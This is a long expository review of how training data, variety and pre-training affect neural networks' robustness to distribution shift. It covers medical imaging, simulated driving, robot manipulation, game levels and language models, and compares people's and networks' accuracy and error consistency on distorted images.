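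In an experiment consistent with this, Lin and Heckel trained some networks only on brain scans without visible disease and others on scans with and without it. Both reconstructed small diseased areas about equally well. Lin and Heckel believe the networks learn local patterns, such as edges and textures, which also occur in healthy tissue. A network that had learned what a whole healthy brain looks like might instead have removed a tumour from the image.

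The studies also measured different things. Lin and Heckel averaged image quality over each dataset, while Compton and colleagues looked for the worst-served group.

In *Enabling Ultra-Fast Cardiovascular Imaging Across Heterogeneous Clinical Environments*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend broad training to heart MRI. Their model, CardioMM, uses a database of 427,465 sets of measurements from 13 centres, five of which they kept for testing. The model receives a text description of the scanner and its settings, so it doesn't have to infer them from the image. They report good results at the five unseen centres and with scans up to 24 times faster than usual.

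### Medical foundation models

Foundation models are large networks pre-trained on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks, but in medicine they can still be sensitive to differences between hospitals. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models for tissue slides and found that all of them strongly encoded the medical centre, partly because laboratories stain tissue differently. Only one encoded biological features more strongly than the centre, and the difference was slight. When a classifier built on these models mistook one cancer for another, it was often because the slide resembled slides of the other cancer from the same centre.

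Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, measured how much this matters for diagnosis. They took six pathology models and four tasks, each with slides from two centres, and trained a classifier on each model's fixed features. They then strengthened the link between centre and diagnosis in the training data, keeping the number of slides the same, and tested the classifiers on slides with no such link. At a medium level, for example, three quarters of the malignant training slides might come from one centre and three quarters of the benign ones from the other. At the highest level, the diagnosis of every training slide could be predicted from its centre alone.

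Accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger, so broad pre-training had not removed the shortcut. Two models trained on both images and text encoded the centre least, and stayed fairly accurate on one breast-cancer task even when the link was strong. Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a statistical correction that removes each centre's typical shift and scale from the features. With ComBat, the combined score for accuracy and robustness fell in 34 of 48 cases, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points. The correction may also have removed useful information about the disease.

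For chest X-rays, *HarMoE* (2026) tries to keep the biases of particular datasets apart from features of disease during pre-training, using separate subnetworks for the biases and shared parts for the disease features. With this design, it expanded the pre-training data from 377,000 to 873,000 images and reports better results on unfamiliar data. Without this separation, more varied X-rays do not reliably help. *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) found no choice of pre-training data that was best at every site, and *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) warns that it is still unclear whether existing measures of diversity predict a model's performance.

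Broad pre-training seems to have a clearer benefit in segmentation, where a network outlines a tumour or another structure. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compared a network trained only for the task with a lightly adapted version of DINOv2, the broadly pre-trained vision transformer. With enough training images, the specialised network matched DINOv2 on data from the same source, and for breast images it needed only a fraction of those available. On data from another source, it still performed worse than DINOv2 when trained on all the available images. As with ordinary photographs, more data of the same kind did not make up for the lack of broad pre-training.

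Results for patient records conflict. In *FoMoH* (2025), a model pre-trained on Stanford records consistently did worse at Columbia University's medical centre than the same model pre-trained on Columbia's own records. The two institutions record patients very differently, with an average of 28.6 distinct events per patient per year at Stanford and 118.4 at Columbia. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), a model pre-trained on other health systems' records did better at Stanford than a model of similar size pre-trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients, when both had only a few local examples of the task to learn from. Over 20% of the medical codes did not match at first, and the researchers translated them into a common set before testing. The need for such translation may explain part of the disagreement, though the studies also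 differ in their models, data and tasks.

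## Driving, robots and language models

Most of the experiments so far gave a network one image and checked one answer. When a network drives a car or moves a robot arm, each decision changes the next image it receives, so a small error can grow. A language model works with text, which has no close equivalent of blur or an unusual camera angle. The findings about training data may therefore not apply to driving, robots or language models.

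### Driving under changed conditions

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained networks to drive in VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into scenes that a simulated car can move through. They described each environment by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time of day (day or night) and other road users (cars or animals). They then tested each network in environments that differed from its training environment in one, two or three factors. For a network trained on dry rural summer days with cars, a rural night changes one factor and an urban night changes two. Each test had 100 episodes of at most 200 steps, or less than seven seconds of driving per episode.

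Changing from rural to urban roads lowered success by 31% on average, as did changing from day to night. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10%, and rain by 7%. The losses did not add up when changes were combined. Changing from a rural day to an urban night lowered success by 29%, slightly less than either change alone, perhaps because street lighting makes edges visible again. Changing from a spring day to a summer night lowered it by 81%, a figure that can only come from training in spring. Spring gave the worst average of the three training environments that Mallak and Maalouf compared directly.

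Broad pre-training made the largest difference. A vision transformer trained only on the driving data succeeded in 57.2% of cases in unfamiliar environments. Its success rate rose to 86.4% when it received fixed features from CLIP instead of raw images, and to 88.5% with features from BLIP-2, another network pre-trained on images and text. The BLIP-2 version takes more than two seconds to process each frame, so it couldn't steer a real car.

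Mallak and Maalouf report that a driving network's score rose 11.8 points, from 45.4% to 57.2%, when they went from 5 training recordings to 14. The 5 recordings were from spring and the 14 from summer. The same kind of network scored 52.4% with 5 summer recordings, so only 4.8 of the 11.8 points can come from having more summer data. A single autumn recording gave 51.5%, more than the five spring ones.

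### Two and three training environments

Mallak and Maalouf tested the effect of variety by training the BLIP-2 version in one, two or three environments. The first was a dry rural summer day with cars, the second was the same at night, and the third was an urban day. The table gives success rates for some of the tests, which keep the conditions of the first environment except where stated.

| Test environment | One training environment | Two | Three |
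|---|---|---|---|
| The first training environment | 100% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Urban | 60.6% | 70.1% | In the training data |
| Urban, rain | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| Urban, rain, animals | 84.8% | 81.0% | 94.1% |
| Rural, night, animals | 86.2% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Rural, winter, snow | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

Adding rural nights to the training data raised success on urban days by almost 10 points, even though urban days don't closely resemble either training environment. But it lowered success on rural nights with animals, which are much more like the added data. Across the twelve unfamiliar environments in which Mallak and Maalouf tested both networks, gains in some roughly offset losses in others, and average success was 90.5% with one training environment and 90.1% with two.

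The third environment, urban days, had a clearer effect. Adding it to the training raised scores on both rainy urban tests by more than 13 points but lowered the score in snow by 5 points. The three networks averaged 94.0%, 92.2% and 95.2% on the ten tests that were unfamiliar to all of them. As with paintings, clipart and sketches, which environment was added mattered more than how many there were. Mallak and Maalouf attribute the small losses elsewhere to the difficulty of fitting several distributions with a network of limited size.

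These differences are uncertain. If each score were a simple success rate over 100 episodes, 60.6% would have a margin of error of about 10 points, although using the same routes for every network makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Environments were also added in only one order, so a different second environment might have helped more.

The network trained in one environment did worse on dry urban days (60.6%) than on rainy urban days (80.7%) or urban nights (84.8%), even though rainy days and nights differ from its training environment in more ways. This may be due to the simulator. VISTA builds its scenes from recordings, so "urban" and "urban, rain" may be different streets, and one may have harder bends. Mallak and Maalouf list the simulation and the coarse factors as limitations.

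### Robots in new rooms

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) uses far more training environments and a real robot. In imitation learning, a network learns to reproduce the movements in human demonstrations. The researchers recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and ran more than 15,000 robot trials. In one task, the robot picks up a capped bottle, makes a pouring motion over a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad.

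They trained networks on 1 to 32 sets of objects in a single room, on the same objects in 1 to 32 environments, or on 1 to 32 environments with different objects in each. Testers then scored each step of the task in 40 trials without knowing which network was controlling the robot. The table gives scores as a share of the maximum.

| Number in training | Pouring, new objects | Pouring, new environments | Pouring, both new | Mouse, both new |
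|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Each added environment or object brought roughly 110 to 120 more demonstrations, so the amount of data grew along with the variety. But variety also helped when the total was held at about 450 demonstrations. With these spread over 4, 8, 16 or 32 environments with different objects, the raw pouring score was 0.59, 0.64, 0.77 and 0.77, and the raw mouse score was 0.39, 0.57, 0.75 and 0.85.

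More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With four environments, doubling the number of demonstrations left the pouring score at 0.59. In a separate test with 16 environments and 64 sets of objects, the pouring score was 0.78 with 800 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400. This makes sense if each room counts as one sample. A thousand demonstrations in one kitchen show in detail how to pour there, but not which features of the room change elsewhere.

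The robot study and Ramanujan and colleagues' wildlife-camera study tested different kinds of variety, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Ramanujan and colleagues, who found that variety did not help, varied the kinds of animals and objects in the pre-training data, whereas the robot study varied the rooms and objects in the task data and then tested on new rooms and objects. The closer counterpart in the wildlife experiment would have been more cameras.

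The gap Y between the score and a perfect 1 shrank roughly as a power law, Y = βX^α, where X is the number of environments or objects and α is negative. The researchers extended the curve for the mouse task and predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 environments with different objects. They fitted each curve to only six points and didn't test this prediction.

For everyday use, the share of fully successful attempts matters more than a partial score. Networks trained in 32 environments succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts on four tasks, including two new ones (folding a towel and unplugging a charger) with 50 demonstrations per environment. Pouring succeeded in only 40% of attempts in one room, but there were only five attempts.

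Pre-training was necessary here too, but so was fine-tuning the pre-trained features. On the pouring task, a vision transformer trained from scratch scored 0.03. One pre-trained with DINOv2 scored 0.90 after full fine-tuning, but 0.00 with its features kept fixed. Fixed features were enough for driving in the simulator, and in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues they were safer than full fine-tuning under shift. Fine-tuning advice from image classification therefore does not transfer directly to robots. Grasping a bottle may need more exact information about position than the fixed features provide.

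### Unseen levels in video games

A program can generate as many game environments as an experimenter wants. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and learns from the rewards it gets. Every network played for the same number of steps, but the number of different levels ranged from 100 to an unlimited supply. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a small network and a larger one.

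| Training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 2,000 | 75.6% | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

With 100 training levels, the larger network did almost perfectly on those levels but failed a third of the unseen ones. With 4,000 training levels, the gap between training and unseen levels was under 2 points. The small network learned much less from the same variety, so the benefit of more levels also depended on the network, as the benefit of mixed training data did in the example with two noisy cues.

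The number of training levels a network needs to play new levels well varies by game. In a maze game from the same paper, a network trained on 1,000 mazes solved 68% of new ones, and it took 128,000 mazes to reach 99%. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Networks needed as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on unseen levels as on the ones they trained on.

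They also trained networks on levels in a fixed order, as many older game benchmarks do. The networks became competent on the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

In many of the games, once the training set had enough levels, adding more also improved performance on the training levels. Image classifiers usually do worse on their training data as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels works as a natural curriculum, in which skills learned on easy levels help with hard ones. If so, variety in a game can have a benefit that variety in labelled photographs does not.

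The analogy with sketches and photographs is also weak because the same program generates the training levels and the unseen ones. These curves therefore show how many examples it takes to cover one broad distribution, not what happens on a level with a new kind of obstacle. Cobbe and colleagues cite work by Justesen and colleagues in which success on levels designed by people depended strongly on the programs that had generated the training levels. The robot study falls in between. Its rooms weren't generated from a formula, but the new ones were still ordinary rooms with a table, a bottle and a mug.

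### Language models and their training text

A language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Its loss is low when it gives the correct one a high probability. Loss on one kind of text can be plotted against loss on another, just as Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy on ordinary pictures against accuracy on shifted ones. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, did this for more than 6,000 saved versions of models, taken at different points in training. The points followed a curve of the form

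L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where L_x and L_y are the losses on the two kinds of text, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a model with that training data could reach on each, and K and κ come from the fit. With invented values of K = 1.5, κ = 1, E_x = 2 and E_y = 3, a model that improves from 4 to 3 on the first text improves from 6 to 4.5 on the second.

They then changed one part of the training at a time to see what moved the curve. Changing the training text moved it substantially. Model size, the length of text the model could process at once and the optimisation settings made almost no difference, and the method of splitting text into fragments made only a small one. Even replacing the transformer Llama with Mamba, which has a very different design, had little effect. Larger or longer-trained models mostly moved along the same curve, as image classifiers moved along their line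 when trained on more data from the same source.

The table gives losses for three Llama models of about 417 million parameters, each trained on roughly 8 billion word fragments. FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational web pages, C4 is a more general web collection, and the Pile was assembled to be diverse (this version leaves out copyrighted text). ARC-Easy and MMLU contain exam questions, while HellaSwag and PIQA test common sense about everyday situations. A lower task loss means the model gives the correct answer a higher probability.

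| Training text | Average over five text collections | ARC-Easy | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 5.73 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 6.25 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 5.96 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.18 |

The model trained on the Pile had the lowest average loss over the text collections, mainly because the other two did badly on the Pile's own text. But it was not the best on any of the four tasks. Training on educational pages gave the best results on exam questions, and training on general web pages gave the best results on everyday situations. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found no single best source of web pictures. Training on a diverse collection seems to help a model handle very unfamiliar text without making it the best at any particular task.

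Like Fang and colleagues' CLIP experiments, this study compares data sources and does not vary diversity itself. Its models are also tiny by current standards.

Two features of the study make its comparison with images looser than the title suggests. First, image researchers usually have a matched pair of tests, such as ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues had no such pair. They plotted every model's loss on FineWeb-Edu on the horizontal axis, even for models trained on other text. They report that this choice doesn't affect their results, and the curves do remain separate. But Shi and colleagues showed that changing the reference distribution can change which image networks look more robust, and the same could happen here. Second, lower loss doesn't always mean higher accuracy. On the harder version of ARC, one model's loss followed the curve closely while its accuracy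 never rose above chance.

### Fine-tuning on one source of text

A more direct counterpart to the image experiments would train a model for one task on data from one source or several, then test it on unseen sources. BOSS, a widely used benchmark that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, covers the single-source case. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes BOSS as having five tasks, each with one large training source and three unseen ones. For judging whether a text is positive or negative, the training source is Amazon reviews. Yuan and colleagues chose the unseen sources for their low similarity to the training source, according to *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024). One of them, DynaSent, contains examples written to mislead models trained on standard data, which makes it similar to ImageNet-A. With only one training source per task, BOSS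 measures how well a skill transfers but not whether a second source would help.

*Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) summarises tests with BOSS in which models that did better on the training source also tended to do better on unseen ones. Image models usually show the same pattern. But the best training method for one source isn't necessarily the best for others. *SAFT* (2024) found that full fine-tuning usually gave the best or second-best accuracy on the training source, while its own method consistently did better on unseen ones.

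The same trade-off appeared in larger commercial models. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, small models from OpenAI and Google, on 10,000 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracy rose substantially on new examples from the same source but fell on harder datasets, as CLIP's accuracy on sketches did after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

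For language models, though, calling a domain "unseen" means only that it was absent from the fine-tuning data. Pre-training data drawn from much of the web probably includes product reviews, social media posts and exam questions, and perhaps some of the test examples. Domain contamination is therefore harder to rule out than for images, where Mayilvahanan and colleagues could at least sort a public training set into photographs and renditions. The companies behind GPT-4o-mini and Gemini do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot sort it in the same way.

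## People and models tested on the same altered images

Noise hides part of the object in a picture, so it lowers people's accuracy as well as a network's. Asking people to label the same altered pictures therefore helps show how much of the network's loss a better observer could have avoided. In the 2018 experiments with pixel noise, people were clearly more accurate than networks that had not trained on the distortion. Later networks have trained on far more data, so repeating the comparison shows how much of that gap has closed.

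### How the tests are run

Hardly anyone knows all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so most laboratory studies use a small set of everyday categories instead. *SATBench* (2022), which measures people's accuracy under different response deadlines, uses 16, like the 2018 experiments. The networks still choose among their 1,000 classes, and a program converts their answers to the 16 categories.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people in a darkened chamber, at a fixed distance from a calibrated screen. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds before a noise pattern replaced it, and the person then chose one of the 16 categories. The short exposure and the noise pattern limit how long the brain can keep working on the picture, which makes the comparison fairer to ordinary image networks, because they pass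 a picture through their layers only once.

Several people labelled exactly the same pictures, so Geirhos and colleagues could compare answers picture by picture. The 90 people completed 85,120 trials, about 950 each. Testing few people on many trials under controlled conditions measures those people precisely but gives less information about how much people differ from one another.

### Error consistency

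A person and a network can have the same accuracy and still fail on different pictures. Suppose each labels 80% of the pictures correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. "Agree" here means only that both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this figure:

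κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two agree on 75% of the pictures, κ = (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.22. A κ of 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance, a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and a negative κ means they tend to fail on different ones.

Raw agreement would be misleading because it is high whenever both observers are accurate. Two observers who are each 95% accurate agree on 90% of the pictures even if they never fail on the same one. By chance, they would agree on 90.5%, so κ in that case is about −0.05.

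κ has its own pitfalls. When two observers differ in accuracy, κ can't reach 1. An observer who is right 80% of the time and one who is right 50% of the time can agree on at most 70% of the pictures, which limits κ to 0.4. Mixing easy and hard pictures raises κ. Suppose two observers with unrelated errors both score 90% on lightly altered pictures and 10% on heavily altered ones. Within each group κ is 0, but over all the pictures together it is 0.64, merely because both find the same group hard. Geirhos and colleagues avoid this by calculating κ separately for each strength of each distortion and then averaging.

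### New photographs

For ordinary photographs, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, took the opposite approach and trained five people, all co-authors, to recognise all 1,000 classes. The five practised for about two months on ImageNet pictures that were not in the test, wrote a guide with detailed entries for 431 classes, and got help with the 118 dog breeds from a dog-show judge. They then labelled 1,000 pictures from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together, and spent a median of 26 seconds on each. They could consult the guide and 100 example pictures per class as they worked.

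Scoring also had to be changed, because each photograph has only one official label, even if it shows a desk, a keyboard and a mug. Three of the five people reviewed more than 180,000 predictions from 72 networks and accepted all the correct ones, including those that differed from the official label. The group later reviewed the people's answers too. About 18% of the ImageNet pictures had more than one correct label.

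| Observer | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| EfficientNet-B8, trained partly on adversarial pictures | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| ResNeXt, pre-trained on a billion Instagram pictures | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

The people lost about half a point on average and the networks lost 5 to 8 points, so the new pictures were not much harder for everyone. Person A was less accurate on ImageNet than the two better networks but more accurate than both on ImageNetV2, so higher accuracy on ImageNet can't explain the difference. A's odds of a correct answer fell from about 11 to 10, while the ResNeXt's fell from about 21 to 9. With only 1,000 pictures, however, each score has a margin of error of 1 to 2 points, so people may have had a small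 loss that the test could not detect.

People and networks have opposite strengths that overall accuracy does not show. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person scored above 99% on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while the best network scored 95% and 89%, respectively. All five people failed on ten of the 2,000 pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks failed on 27 pictures, including 19 of objects.

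Participants A, B and C had reviewed labels for the test images, then stayed away from the data for six months. Their earlier exposure is unlikely to explain the result, since D and E had never seen the images and did about as well.

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a very large vision transformer had made on about 20,000 ImageNet pictures. They judged 298 of them to be correct, unclear or caused by a faulty label, which raised the network's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. This is close to Person E's 97.3%, although the two figures come from different selections of pictures and slightly different rules. But people would find about 40% of the remaining mistakes obviously wrong, such as labelling dough as a jigsaw puzzle. The share was about the same among the network's mistakes on ImageNetV2, though this doesn't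 show whether it made more mistakes there than on ImageNet.

There is less evidence for ObjectNet's household photographs. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) gave networks only the part of each picture that contained the object. Their performance rose by 20% to 30% but remained at least 15% below their performance on ImageNet. This figure covers only networks, so it doesn't show how many of the photographs people would also get wrong.

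*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tested people on unusual angles, one of the changes in ObjectNet. Each person labelled 49 pictures of upright and rotated objects, including 15 that the network EfficientNet had got wrong. When the pictures stayed on the screen until the person answered, people took 2 seconds on average and found the task very easy. They had already seen the pictures briefly in an earlier round, though the researchers expected this to make little difference.

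### Seventeen sets of altered pictures

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures. Twelve sets use changes such as noise, low contrast, rotation or false colours, many at several strengths. The other five contain sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of an artwork, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Each network had trained on between about a million and nearly a billion pictures.

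The best networks were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets. People did better on sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and blurred pictures. Averaged over all the sets, Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million pictures, was much more accurate than people. A vision transformer pre-trained on 14 million pictures also did better than people.

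The size of the training set had the largest effect on accuracy, but design mattered too. Vision transformers trained on a million pictures already beat standard convolutional networks. The larger collections were also broader, so the comparison does not separate quantity from variety. It also does not rule out domain contamination. Geirhos and colleagues think CLIP is unlikely to have trained on many of their exact distortions, but likely to have trained on more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than ImageNet networks had.

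Networks trained with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels, did unusually well on noise, low contrast and pictures reduced to fine detail. Their training had included cropping, flipping, colour changes and blur, but no noise. Ordinary networks trained with the same augmentations did just as well, so the benefit came from the augmentations and extended to changes that were not among them.

Geirhos and colleagues tested five versions of ResNet-50 and found that the more strongly a network had been adversarially trained to resist attacks, the worse it did on random distortions. A 90-degree rotation alone led to a 50% drop in accuracy. Yet the same training made the networks rely more on shape and less on texture, as people do, so a network can use more human-like cues without having human-like robustness.

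They also tried to find out why CLIP did well. They had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet training pictures and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. It was no more robust than one trained on the original labels, so better labels are unlikely to be the explanation. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method did very poorly on the altered pictures, so the method alone is not enough.

### Which pictures people and networks get wrong

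On the 12 sets where networks were ahead, the more accurate networks made errors no more like people's. On the other five, accuracy almost perfectly predicted error consistency, which measures how much networks and people get the same pictures wrong. On sketches, CLIP and a network trained on 940 million pictures were almost as consistent with people in their errors as people were with one another.

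Most of the other networks failed on the same sketches as each other, whatever their design or training method. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this is because the networks trained on similar data and learned the same shortcuts. They tested two predictions of this idea. Two networks of different designs that had both trained on ImageNet made much more similar errors than two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Stylized ImageNet. The errors of a ResNet-50 were also more similar to those of a flexible vision transformer than to those of a network restricted to small patches of the picture. Both results fit the explanation, though neither identifies the shortcuts.

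The training objective influences errors as well as the training data. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept the data and design fixed and changed only the objective, which ranged from learning only to assign labels to learning only which pictures are likely to occur. The networks closest to people had trained on a mixture of the two objectives. This held on all six comparisons with people, including error consistency on distorted pictures.

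### Distortions that are rare on the web

Blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common online, so a high score on such distortions may only reflect domain contamination. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six distortions that they expected to be rare even in large web collections:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of a similar colour.
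- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.

To check that the distortions were unusual, Li and colleagues compared the features that a CLIP network computes for different image collections. By their measure, the distance from LAION was about 70 for the new images and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The new set is therefore less like LAION than ImageNet-C is, but LAION could still contain similar images, since photographic mosaics and glitch art exist online.

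They applied the distortions at five strengths to photographs from ImageNet's test set, sorted into 16 categories, which gave more than 130,000 pictures. Nineteen students labelled 600 pictures each, or 11,400 trials in total. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and 2 seconds to answer, and earned a small bonus for high accuracy. The practice rounds used other distortions, so the students could not get used to the ones in the test.

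Li and colleagues also tested 58 networks. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. The "best person" and "best network" may differ from row to row. The last two columns give results for a large CLIP vision transformer before and after fine-tuning on the distortions.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network listed | CLIP transformer | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
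| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The best networks were far ahead of the best person on the last three distortions and roughly level on the first three. Each student labelled about 300 pictures with a given distortion, so an individual score has a margin of error of around 6 points, which is larger than the best person's lead on mosaics. The best network overall, a large vision transformer called EVA-G, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. The average person scored 47.0%, and the highest human scores on the six distortions averaged 55.2%.

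Older networks were still well behind people. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9%. Pre-training on web data did not always give a better result. A medium-sized vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K averaged 47.1%, while one of similar size pre-trained on LAION averaged 36.4%. The LAION network also split images into larger patches, which may account for some of the difference.

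### Fine-tuning on the new distortions

To test whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information to be recognised, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the CLIP transformer on about 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose on all six, from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, and barely changed on unaltered pictures, falling from 99.8% to 99.2%. The distorted pictures therefore contained far more usable information than people or the original network had extracted.

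The size of the gain on stickers is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its separate results for the five strengths average about 45% before fine-tuning and 61% after. The results for geometric shapes are similarly inconsistent.

The experiment also shows the limits of broad training. The transformer had been pre-trained on about two billion captioned pictures, yet it gained more than 40 points on vertical lines from training on that distortion directly. This agrees with the earlier results on renditions and noise, where training on similar pictures helped most. The test after fine-tuning covered only the same six distortions and ordinary pictures, so it doesn't show whether the network became more robust to distortions it wasn't trained on.

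Li and colleagues report error consistency (κ) between people and networks of 0 to 0.4, although the figure caption gives 0.15 to 0.45. They conclude that the networks use different strategies from people. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because only one person labelled each picture, so we don't know how well people agree with each other on these pictures. Chang Ortega and colleagues report agreement between people of about 0.39 on the sets from 2021, and by that standard 0.4 would not be low. Also, κ can't reach 1 when a network is much more accurate than people. If the network's accuracy is 67.5% and people's is 47.0%, the maximum is about 0.6.

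### Measuring difficulty by human accuracy

Comparisons across distortions have another problem, which is that their strengths have no common unit. Nobody can say in advance how much blur is equivalent to a given amount of noise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, solve this by measuring how much each distortion lowers people's accuracy:

Δ = (average logit on altered pictures − average logit on unaltered pictures) / s

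Here s is the standard deviation of people's logits on unaltered pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's average logit on unaltered pictures is 3 (about 95% accuracy) and that s is 0.5. A blur that lowers the average logit to 1 (about 73% accuracy) has a score of (1 − 3) / 0.5 = −4. Noise that also lowers it to 1 gets the same score, however different the noisy and blurred pictures look.

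Xu and colleagues applied this to 14 of the 17 sets from 2021. They used a statistical procedure to sort the conditions into four groups: almost unaltered, mildly difficult, very difficult, and so difficult that people were only guessing. They left the last group out of the comparison because observers who are both guessing have no meaningful pattern of errors to share. People's wrong answers depended more on difficulty than on the type of distortion.

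They then compared the errors of 31 networks with people's. Their score averaged κ with a second measure, also corrected for chance, of how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. They divided this average by the agreement between people on the same pictures.

| Difficulty for people | Ranking by similarity of errors to people's |
|---|---|
| Mild | CLIP-type networks and convolutional networks above vision transformers |
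| Strong | CLIP-type networks and vision transformers above convolutional networks |

The paper's introduction gives the opposite order for convolutional networks and vision transformers, but its detailed results, discussion and abstract all agree with the table. Under strong blur and strong noise, the κ between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero. An average over all strengths would not show this reversal.

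All the convolutional networks and most of the vision transformers were trained on the standard ImageNet collection, so the difference between those two families probably comes more from design than from data. The grouping is imperfect because it counts EfficientNet, a convolutional network, as a vision transformer. The CLIP-type networks differed in both their training data and their use of captions, and either could explain why they resembled people more consistently. No network agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

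### Viewing time, backgrounds and categories

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might have scored higher with more than 200 milliseconds per picture. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), people who saw a picture for a tenth of a second reached 92% of the accuracy they had with two seconds, but heavily distorted pictures may need longer. Short viewing time can't explain all of the networks' lead, because the students in the study by Li and colleagues had 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the 2021 tests, and the best networks still clearly beat them on three distortions.

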